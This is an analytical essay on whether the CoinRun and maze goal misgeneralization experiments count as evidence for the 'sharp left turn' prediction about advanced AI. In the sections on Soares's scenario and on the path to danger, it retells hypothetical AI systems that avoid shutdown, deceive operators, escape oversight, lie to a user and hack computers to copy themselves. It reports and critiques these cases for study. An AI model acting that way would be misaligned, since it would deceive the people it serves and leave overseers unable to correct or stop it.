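# CoinRun and maze goal misgeneralization as evidence about the sharp left turn

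## What the sharp left turn predicts and why game experiments are compared with it

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent to play it with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped to the end of the level, often going straight past the coin.

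Some writers on AI risk see the CoinRun result as a small version of the sharp left turn, a prediction about much more powerful systems. The prediction is that an AI's capabilities will one day generalize to situations very unlike any in its training, but its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its designers want, will not. In the game, too, the agent's skill survived the change but the intended aim did not. Whether the comparison holds depends on exactly what happened in the experiment, which was rather artificial, and on exactly what the prediction claims.

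### Reward, policy and proxy goal

The CoinRun agent was trained with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a beginner's guide, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At every step the agent gets a full or partial observation of the environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number for how good or bad the current state is. Training pushes the agent toward behaviour that brings a high total reward. In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin.

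Training produces a policy, the network's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The CoinRun network takes in the pixels of the screen and outputs a move. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that tended to bring reward become more frequent. The reward affects the network only through these adjustments, so it is misleading to picture it as something the finished agent knows about and tries to get. Langosco and colleagues did not continue training the agent on the test levels, so missing a hundred coins there would not change it.

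On the training levels, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right would collect the same reward. Reaching the coin is the intended goal, because the reward is given for that. Moving right is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns the same reward in training. The same researchers ran a maze experiment with the same structure, in which the intended goal was a piece of cheese and the proxy goal was the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training. Telling the two goals apart by watching the agent requires a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations the agent trained on and those it meets later, such as a coin in a new place.

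According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough to give the agent a robust skill, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail on a new level. Second, some proxy goal must be correlated with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. They call both conditions weak, because almost every real problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee the failure. The goal the agent learns depends mostly on which one is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. A proxy may be easier because it can rely on simpler features or provide more frequent rewards along the way.

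### Two ways to fail after a shift

According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), safe behaviour in a new situation requires a policy both to act capably and to use its capabilities to pursue the designer's intended goal. A policy can fail at either one.

If the agent no longer acts competently, researchers call this a capability generalization failure. In their slides on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a change in image contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees. If the agent still acts capably but pursues something other than the intended goal, the failure is goal misgeneralization.

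The same agent can show both kinds of failure, depending on how its environment changes. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It does not know the order at the start, but in training an expert bot walks the correct route, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. When they leave the view alone and replace the expert with a bot that always takes a wrong route, the agent skilfully follows that bot around the obstacles and collects one penalty after another, even though it can observe the penalties. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually finish with a reward of 0 or 1, but the capable follower finishes well below zero. People who worry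 about powerful AI care more about the second kind of failure because a system that stays competent can steer toward arbitrarily bad outcomes, while one that breaks down does limited harm.

The two groups define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent behave in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. They call behavior goal-directed if the agent's path through the environment is more probable for an agent optimizing some reward than for a fixed routine optimizing nothing. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra tuning would teach it to achieve that goal much faster than learning from scratch would. If the agent lacks this capability, they count the case as a capability generalization failure.

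Both definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues say an agent has a goal if an observer can view its behaviour as performing some task well, and they state that the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Under these definitions, "the agent pursues the right-hand end of the level" describes only where the agent goes. It is harder to determine whether anything in the network should be called a goal.

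Goal misgeneralization is different from *goal misspecification*, the usual name for a training objective that fails to capture what the designers wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to distinguish the two, since an agent can learn the wrong goal even if its designers specify the right one perfectly. CoinRun's reward was correct, since it was always for getting the coin.

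It is less clear how much goal misgeneralization matters outside games. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which also uses the coin example, noted that researchers had observed it in narrow AI systems. The report found little evidence that it was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems at the time.

### Soares's scenario

The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Soares guesses that at some point a team will get an AI that generalizes well enough, and far enough outside its training, to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would be good enough at them to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. Probably nobody would have trained it for its most impressive feats, just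 as humans reached the moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineering. In this scenario, alignment that had looked sound proves shallow and fails to generalize as the AI's capabilities leap.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, whether directly or through relatives. Apes do things that serve this end, but they eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, since they cannot reason about fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they did not start pursuing it as a goal. They went on liking food and sex for their own sake, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Anyone who had judged the apes well aligned with genetic fitness would have been relying on behaviour that lasted only while the apes had few other options.

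Langosco and colleagues draw the same parallel to explain their games. They note that humans tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants, and they trace public discussion of the analogy back to at least 2016. This parallel is part of why people so readily compare the games with the sharp left turn. In CoinRun, the coin corresponds to genetic fitness and the end of the level to rich food. People disagree about how far evolution is a guide to AI training. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

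Soares also tells a story involving video games, in which an imaginary team called OpenMind trains its systems in many games and simulated worlds and succeeds in getting them to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. The systems let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for having a low impact on the world. They also answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy after all. Then the system goes through the sharp left turn. The training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely carries over, but the training that made it accept shutdown stops working. The system starts trying to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception helps. In this story everything goes well in the games, whereas in CoinRun the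 failure appeared inside the game as soon as the researchers moved the coin.

Soares has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, is one way a sharp left turn could happen, but he says in a footnote that it is not what he means by the term. Humans outstripped the other animals without the understanding or control of their own minds that self-improvement would require. He argues that goals would lag behind because a system can learn the same lessons about how to think well from many different tasks, while nothing comparable pulls its goals toward the ones its designers prefer.

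Soares also says we have already had most of the advance warning he expects, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He lists a few things that might change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence, or capability thresholds that systems pass without any turn, but the list does not include good scores on moral questions. He does not cite CoinRun, but the experiment is appealing as evidence because it seems to show the predicted pattern in a system too weak to hurt anyone.

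### The separate claims inside the prediction

Soares told a story, and a story is hard to hold up against an experiment. Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, took it apart into numbered claims. (All four also worked with Shah on *Goal Misgeneralization*.) Their breakdown runs as follows:

- Claim 1: capabilities generalize far. Some AI system performs impressively and goes on performing well in many new domains, without training or tuning for them.
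- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in the different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a discrete transition, as opposed to gradually.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before now fail during this transition.
- Claim 3: humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system as it goes through.

Claim 1 is in the list because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it would have to use abilities it had learned for other purposes. Under claim 2, the new system gets its capability from something new, or reaches a qualitatively higher level of capability, so keeping it aligned takes different kinds of techniques rather than adjustments to old ones. Claim 3 can come true if people fail to notice what is happening, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, if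 they notice but cannot make enough progress on alignment in time, or through a mixture of the two.

Someone can reject claims 1a and 1b and still expect a sharp left turn, though the word "sharp" makes this easy to forget. Both claims raise the level of risk, and Soares's account, in which capabilities leap and alignment fails at the same time, relies on both. The one-sentence definition in the *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, is that capabilities generalize across many domains while earlier alignment properties fail to. This definition leaves out speed, so a capability jump, meaning a large rise in what a system can do over a short period, belongs to claim 1b. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest how a jump might happen. A system could improve gradually at many things while one missing skill, such as an understanding of its own situation,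 holds most of them back. When it gains that skill, the others become much more useful at once. Claim 1 doesn't require a jump, but it does require capabilities to generalize to domains that training never covered, which is much more than keeping an old skill in a new setting.

Confidence in claims 1b and 3 has shifted as AI has developed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that some researchers now find alignment easier than they had expected, because progress has been incremental and they can learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, argues in the article that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, still fear there will not be enough time for that. Soares has not softened his view either. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote,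 holds that an AI surpassing humans in every capacity is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

Steven Byrnes's main argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025) was that good behaviour in existing systems cannot settle the matter if the turn still lies ahead. He describes optimists as saying that an AI with a robust motive to be obedient or helpful will keep that motive in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists ask whether the motive is robust enough for what comes next, when the AI keeps changing its own concepts, ideas and available options. On that view, direct evidence does not exist yet, so people argue from substitutes such as evolution and the game experiments.

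The games can provide evidence about claims 1 and 2 at most. Claim 3 is about whether people notice in time and manage to respond, which CoinRun doesn't test because the researchers moved the coin themselves and so already knew to look for a failure.

The experiments have three competing interpretations. The first is that they show the central asymmetry of the sharp left turn on a small scale, because the agents' capability carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. The second is that they lack the rise in capability that defines the turn, because the agents only kept a skill they already had. The third is that they show an ordinary ambiguity in the training data, in which the reward fitted two goals equally well and the network learned the one its designers did not intend.

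## The CoinRun and maze experiments

All three interpretations start from the same four experiments, which Langosco and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2021 and presented in 2022 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. People who worry about advanced AI had discussed goal misgeneralization for years without an example in a trained agent, and the team set out to produce one. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post about the project that uses the team's first name for goal misgeneralization, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) hoped the examples would convince machine learning researchers that the problem was real. The experiments show that the failure can happen, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because the researchers picked settings in which they expected it.

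### The levels, the network and the training

The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games for testing reinforcement learning. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it because they suspected that many game-playing agents were memorizing routes instead of learning to play (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program generates the levels, which for CoinRun means choosing the platforms, crates and obstacles. It can produce a practically endless supply, so researchers can always test an agent on levels it has never played.

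Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did far better on familiar levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another test, agents played through the levels in a fixed order. They became good at the first several, but changing the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 levels, so a lack of variety in the layouts is unlikely to explain the goal misgeneralization they found.

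The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Its network is *feedforward*, meaning that it stores nothing from one input to the next. It also gets only one frame at a time, so it can't remember a coin it has already passed. However, Cobbe and colleagues designed the standard games to need little or no memory, and found that networks with memory scored about the same as networks without it.

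Langosco and colleagues trained the network with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which alternates between letting the current policy play for a while and adjusting the network based on the results, with a limit on how far each adjustment should go. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) recommends a version that applies this limit to the ratio of a move's new probability to its old one. If a move turned out better than expected, the algorithm makes it more likely, but raising the ratio above 1.2 brings no further gain. If the move turned out worse, the algorithm makes it less likely, with no further gain from lowering the ratio below 0.8. The expectation comes from a second output of the network, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come.

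Training stops after 200 million time steps, and the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed during the test. The agent has not seen the changed kind of level before the test, except in one series of CoinRun and maze runs with deliberately varied training.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In standard CoinRun, the character has to get past stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms, and touching the coin ends the level. The coin is always at the far right, so the researchers could train on the standard game and change only the test, by putting the coin at a random place the character could reach.

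On these levels the agent generally ignored the coin, though it picked up some by running or jumping into them on the way to the end. The behaviour was the same across ten *random seeds* (training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions).

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) expresses the ambiguity using two rewards, *R*, given when the agent first gets the coin, and *R′*, given when it first reaches the right-hand end. Goal misgeneralization then means that the agent behaves like a good *R′*-policy in both training and the test, but like a good *R*-policy only in training.

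jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that their team had not trained, which Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published earlier as part of a study of how such networks process images. On levels with a moved coin, this agent also ran to the end and ignored the coin unless it bumped into it. Hilton pointed out in a comment on the post that his group's model had learned an older version of CoinRun, in which small grey squares in the corner of the screen showed the character's speed. The test levels lacked these squares, so the check, though useful, changed two things at once. Hilton nevertheless had "no doubt" that the end of the level, and not the coin, was the better description of what the agent was trying to reach.

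Langosco and colleagues present "move right" only as a hypothesis that fits the behaviour, and they mention a rival, that the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. They need only some plausible proxy goal to show that the failure exists. Their further tests favoured "move right" as the explanation for the agent's actions, though the critic's estimates suggested the goal was the wall.

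### Scoring the failures

"Generally ignored" is not a number. To get numbers, the researchers trained a series of agents on different mixes of levels, from none with a randomly placed coin up to a fifth. (Even a small share made the failure much rarer.) They scored each agent on two outcomes:

- Capability failure: the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end. They measured this on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end.
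- Goal misgeneralization: the agent misses the coin and gets to the end of the level. They measured this on the shifted levels, where the coin could be anywhere.

The two rates come from different levels, so they need not sum to any particular total. An agent that falls into a chasm on a shifted level before reaching the coin or the end counts toward neither rate. A low rate of goal misgeneralization could therefore mean that the agent pursues coins, that it often hits them by accident, or that it often dies first.

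The researchers measured the capability-failure rate on levels where little or nothing had shifted, so it also doesn't directly measure whether the agent's skill survived the shift. The cases of misgeneralization are better evidence of that. An agent counts as misgeneralizing only if it gets through the whole of a shifted level, so it must have kept its skill in each of these cases.

An agent that runs and jumps from one side of a level to the other will collect some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline for how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would still collect it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts. If the baseline policy plays as well as the real agents do, then seeing the coin had a small effect on where they went. That effect might not amount to pursuing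 the coin, but it is a slight exaggeration to say that the agents, on average, ignored the coin completely.

Armstrong and colleagues, at the company Aligned AI, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and with a different baseline. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which sounds like a lot for an agent that is supposed to be ignoring coins. But a crude policy that just cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. They think the remaining 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer runs into more coins. (They confirmed with one of the original researchers that the two groups had used different baselines, so their percentages are not comparable.)

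The crude policy's high score fits an earlier result from Cobbe and colleagues, who trained a policy on ordinary CoinRun levels with the screen fully masked. It scored about 5 out of 10. Each coin gives a reward of 10, so the policy reached the end of roughly half the levels without seeing anything.

This makes the percentage of coins collected rather weak evidence about what an agent is aiming at, and individual episodes are better evidence. On one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent. On the same level, an agent they had retrained with their own method, using the coin as the target, turned round and fetched it. That agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels overall, which gives a rough idea of how far above 59% an agent could score.

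### Cheese in the corner

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese placed at random in a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. Following a suggestion by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues fixed the cheese in the top-right corner during training, then tested the mouse on the original game. (For CoinRun, they trained on the original game and tested on an altered one.) The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. It still tended to do so when the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region near the corner during training.

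In one way, this experiment, called Maze I, is better evidence than CoinRun that a real skill carried over. An agent can get far in CoinRun by holding down one direction and jumping. In Maze I, the mouse found its way through mazes it had never seen, and reaching the top right of a maze often requires going left or down first. A fixed habit of pressing "up" and "right" would have left it stuck in the first dead end.

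jbkjr and Langosco guessed that both agents learned to pursue a place rather than an object because a policy like "go as far right as possible" is simple in terms of the actions it requires, whereas reaching the coin or the cheese depends on recognizing something on the screen. One commenter, adamShimi, doubted that the maze was so similar to CoinRun, because getting to a corner of a maze seems much more complicated than always moving right.

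### A yellow gem or a red line

Maze II removes location as a cue. The training goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so no corner or direction predicted the reward. The test mazes contained two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the mouse could pursue either the colour or the shape of the training goal, but not both.

Langosco and colleagues report that the mouse went for the gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102. The figure leaves out mazes in which the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem, because touching the line first in those mazes is not evidence of a preference. Some mazes are bound to be like this, since the algorithm that builds them leaves only one route between any two squares. Occasionally the mouse got stuck in a corner. An earlier version of the experiment had the same result. The mouse was trained with a yellow gem, and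 when tested with a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always chose the star.

Whether this was a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The mouse competently pursued the wrong goal if it was supposed to collect lines, but it behaved as intended if it was supposed to collect yellow objects. The training levels don't favour either goal, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if lines were the intended goal.

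In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) report another problem, which they noticed while trying to reproduce the result with the original code. Shrinking the screen image to 64 by 64 pixels sometimes removed the objects entirely. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many trials the mouse could see the gem but not the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore call the original result "relatively weak", and suggest that the mouse may also have learned a general search rule, such as following the left-hand wall, for the training levels where it could not see its goal.

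With those rates of disappearance, a mouse with no preference would reach the gem first in about 65% of trials, if it went to the only object it could see and was equally likely to reach either one first when it saw both or neither. That is well short of the 89%, so the mouse probably has some real preference for the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's own experiments support this. They built a simpler version in which both objects were always visible, the colours matched exactly, and the 5 by 5 mazes had no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels. Nearly all kept their skill (a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random). Most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red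 line, but several navigated just as well and showed no preference.

When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem, so they appeared to prefer shape to colour. The likely explanation is that the network receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green grid could also find a green line there, while an agent that relied on the red grid could not detect the green line nearly as well and went to the gem. Which grid an agent relied on varied with the seed. "The mouse prefers colour to shape" accurately summarises Maze II, but it describes the choice in human terms, and the network seems to have been tracking something more arbitrary than colour as people see it.

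### Keys and chests

The fourth experiment, Keys and Chests, is also set in a maze. Matthew Barnett proposed the design in 2019 as a simple way to show a mismatch of this kind. Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, a Procgen game about keys and locks. The agent picks up keys by walking over them. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest and uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns reward.

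In training there were twice as many chests as keys. The number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, so an agent that collected every key it could find and opened chests along the way did very well. In the test the researchers reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the row of collected keys that the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen, even though there were still unopened chests.

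In CoinRun, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin were the same event during training. Here, by contrast, picking up a key earned no reward, even in training. It was only a means to the reward, but the agent behaved as though it were an end. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which makes picking up keys easier to learn from.

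The keys-and-chests failure is also milder. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still gets the full reward, but later, and PPO discounts later rewards slightly. The serious losses come from episodes in which the agent never returns to the chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" might fit just as well. On that description, the agent has kept the intended goal but pursues it inefficiently.

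Later researchers have kept the design. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the proxy goal rewards collecting keys as well as chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal have 10 keys and 3 chests. With 3 keys, a policy that follows the proxy picks them up slightly too early and then opens chests as usual, so it is hard to distinguish from a policy with the intended goal. With 10 keys, it makes long detours that make the difference easy to see.

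### The two conditions and the limits of the results

Langosco and colleagues treat two conditions as necessary for goal misgeneralization: varied training, and a proxy that stops correlating with the reward in the test. The agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on a fixed sequence of levels illustrate the first, since they could no longer play competently once the sequence changed, and so could not skillfully pursue a wrong goal. The second is necessary because an agent that earned a high reward in training must have been pursuing, in effect, something that correlated with the reward there. It can play well in the test and still earn little only if that correlation no longer holds.

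Variety in the training levels protects against this failure only if it is the right kind. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in almost everything, but the coin was always at the end. Training on them taught the agent to handle any arrangement of platforms and enemies, and gave it no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

An agent could meet both conditions and still learn to go for the coin, so the experiments give no way to predict which proxy a new agent will learn, or whether it will learn one. In the 2021 preprint, the team acknowledged that its examples did not prove the failure would occur in problems that matter in practice, though it thought there were good arguments that it would. It also acknowledged that a better classification might one day replace the distinction between capability failures and goal failures.

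Langosco and colleagues' firmest caveat is that their work does not demonstrate or address *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model itself optimizes, for example by searching through possible plans for the one that best serves its own objective. Much of the early discussion of misgeneralized goals assumed a system like this. Such a system could be dangerous in ways that go beyond missing a moved coin, since it might in theory deceive people or seek power even in situations just like those it was trained on. But an agent can misgeneralize without any inner search. A network that has only learned to respond to most frames of CoinRun with "right" or "jump" would also run past the coin.

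## The view that the results show the central asymmetry on a small scale

People who see CoinRun as a miniature sharp left turn base their case on what training corrects, so their case doesn't require the agent to have searched through plans. Bad play reduced the agent's reward on every kind of level, whereas pursuing the wrong goal didn't reduce it as long as the coin stayed at the end. Soares and Yudkowsky expect a similar imbalance in far more powerful systems, and they think it has a general cause.

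### Why skill would outrun alignment

Soares describes good capabilities as something like an *attractor well*, a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. Many kinds of training push an AI toward the same capabilities because they teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. The lessons agree because they reflect a simple logical structure. He compares this to arithmetic, where a few laws explain what happens whenever people pool their apples and divide them up. An AI that learns these lessons from one set of tasks can use them on tasks it wasn't trained for.

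The well does not determine the AI's objective, which Soares calls a free parameter. Accurate beliefs and good plans help with almost any objective, so improving them does not favour the one the designers intended. He sees no second well that would pull the AI's objective toward the designers'. In his evolution analogy, clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs but not to stop enjoying good meals. He also expects growing capability to break alignment that seemed to be working. For example, an AI may have learned to accept shutdown, but almost any objective is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, so better planning works against that habit.

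Yudkowsky puts more weight on where corrections come from. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that reality "hits back" at a false belief. The belief leads to wrong predictions, which count as errors in training, and *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, corrects the belief. It corrects a faulty method of forming beliefs in the same way. But a goal that fits all the training cases and goes wrong only on a wider range of cases produces no training error to correct. He adds that a relatively simple core structure explains why general intelligence works at all, and that alignment has no such core. He concludes that once capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than alignment.

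Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope take the opposite view, which Byrnes summarizes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. They argue that working out what people want is usually easier than working out how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, so an AI with human preferences could apply them to things it does not yet know how to do. This is a good argument about an AI that already has the right preferences, but the CoinRun agent did well in training, on a correct reward, without acquiring the right preference.

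### The same steps in CoinRun

An agent that mistimes a jump over a saw dies and gets no reward, wherever the coin is. The saws and chasms therefore correct the agent's mistakes, as reality does in Yudkowsky's argument. Nothing in training corrected its choice of destination in the same way. More training would have made the agent better at reaching the end of the level, which served both goals equally well. In Soares's terms, the destination was the free parameter, and something other than the reward, such as which goal was easier to learn, had to determine it.

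Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin during training does correct the wrong goal, but they had to know what to move. Mistakes of skill show up on ordinary levels without anyone foreseeing them, while correcting a goal requires someone to think of and build a level on which the two goals lead to different places. This is easy with a coin and a wall. Shah and colleagues list some features that stay fixed throughout the training of a real system: there is no major world war, clean water is fairly cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. A goal could depend on any of these without anyone noticing, and designers can't vary them all. This is probably the best argument for taking CoinRun seriously, since it applies to strong systems as much as to weak ones.

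The comparison is weaker for skills. Soares's argument concerns general lessons about how to think, whereas the CoinRun agent learned to get past saws and chasms. Its skill survived the test because moving the coin left the saws and chasms as they had been in training. A different change can break the skill first, as happened when Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down. CoinRun therefore shows a goal failing under a change that hardly challenged the skill. An experiment would have to challenge both to a similar degree to show that skills are generally more robust than goals.

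### From a missed coin to a dangerous system

Langosco and colleagues argue that an advanced AI system can do more harm by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal than by breaking down. A system with the wrong goal might seek power or deceive its operators to reach that goal, and it might stop them from shutting it down. They add that if complex tasks are full of proxies, it may be very hard to predict which objective a trained system will have.

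The harm a wrong goal does depends on what the agent can affect. In CoinRun the worst outcome is a missed coin, so the argument for danger rests entirely on the assumption that a future system will be powerful. Shah and colleagues use three hypothetical cases to try to fill in the steps between such failures and serious harm.

Suppose two AI systems are both very knowledgeable and intelligent. One does its task as the designers intended. The other has some undesired goal, but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well for now. Both act identically during training, so even a perfect reward cannot distinguish them. They are like the coin-seeking and right-moving agents, except that the deceptive system also looks for a way to escape human oversight.

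In the second case, an AI learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. The user, Alice, likes to meet her friends in restaurants, and the AI learns to book restaurants when it should have learned to book whatever she prefers. When the pandemic comes, she asks for a video call. The AI reminds her how much she has missed the curry at Thai Noodle, and when she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. The pandemic has the same effect as moving the coin in CoinRun, because it separates the goal the AI learned from the intended one. The scheduler is worse than the CoinRun agent because it can persuade Alice to change her mind.

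The third case is closest to a sharp left turn. A company trains an AI to write software, and human programmers click "merge" to accept its good work. The AI learns the goal of getting people to click "merge". At first the best way to do that is to write useful code, so nobody sees a problem. From reading the internet, the AI learns that it is a neural network and that the researchers monitoring it would shut it down if it did something catastrophic. Once it can avoid detection, it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to click "merge". Pursuing this proxy goal stops serving the intended one because the AI has become more capable, without any outside change like the pandemic.

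Shah and colleagues say they expect the hacker story to be quite implausible as written, though they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The three cases show how an ambiguity like CoinRun's could matter in a powerful system. They are not further evidence that it will, because the writers supplied every step that makes the outcome catastrophic (the knowledge of being watched, the lying, and the hacking).

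### How recent papers cite the games

Papers on AI risk now routinely cite the game results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two possible sources of misalignment, a flawed specification of the task and goal misgeneralization, and cites both Langosco's and Shah's groups for the second. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the experiments among its examples of relevant evidence. It adds the caveat, which seems about right, that they concern narrow systems and that researchers dispute the extrapolation to large language models.

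The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin agent only to illustrate how misalignment can arise, and elsewhere says the evidence is insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of control. Its description of the agent as going to the coin's original location is slightly wrong. When Langosco and colleagues made the level's end wall passable, the agent ran through the wall and past that location all 114 times it got there.

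Some papers claim more than the experiments showed. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models can acquire internal goal structures of their own, and they call studies of this kind the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". But Langosco and colleagues inferred a goal from where the agent went, and they explicitly left open whether the network optimized anything internally. Pierucci and colleagues also draw the general lesson that capabilities generalize while goals do not, although the experiments show only that this can happen.

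The survey *AI Deception* (2025) goes further, putting goal misgeneralization at the top of a "Deception Ladder". It describes the proxy as a "persistent, independent goal" that the system has internalized, like a student who has come to care about getting an A+ and cheats on the final to get it. The CoinRun agent deceived nobody, and nothing in the experiment shows that its goal was "persistent" in any strong sense. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so the researchers never checked whether the agent would keep running right once training started to penalize it.

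### Whether the failure grows with capability

CoinRun refutes the claim that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal, because one clear counterexample is enough. It does not show how often the failure happens or whether it becomes more common as systems improve. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is.

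Their companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes how much work some of these examples took. Two of the failures appeared on their own, but the team spent a long time adjusting some of its games before an agent learned to play competently, and many other ideas never worked well enough to publish. In one attempt, the team guessed that a language model used to summarizing news would learn to value stating facts about the world, and would therefore invent some when given an essay that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but its overall behaviour just looked weird, and the team could not honestly describe it as competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

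A commenter on the post concluded that systems can misgeneralize while staying surprisingly competent, but that they don't do so by default. A member of the team replied that this was a fair conclusion about systems at the time, which were not particularly general or competent, but not about future ones, which would predictably become more so. The failed attempts give this reply some support. If weak systems mostly lose their competence in strange situations, they can rarely pursue a wrong goal competently there. A system that stays competent in more situations has more chances to fail in this dangerous way.

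However, this argument is about what kind of failure to expect, and the total number of failures could still fall. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) expects it to, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that misgeneralization becomes narrower and less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as it does in humans. An agent that knows only keys and chests may start hoarding keys, but he thinks a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about this, it answered that collecting keys without opening chests would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests.

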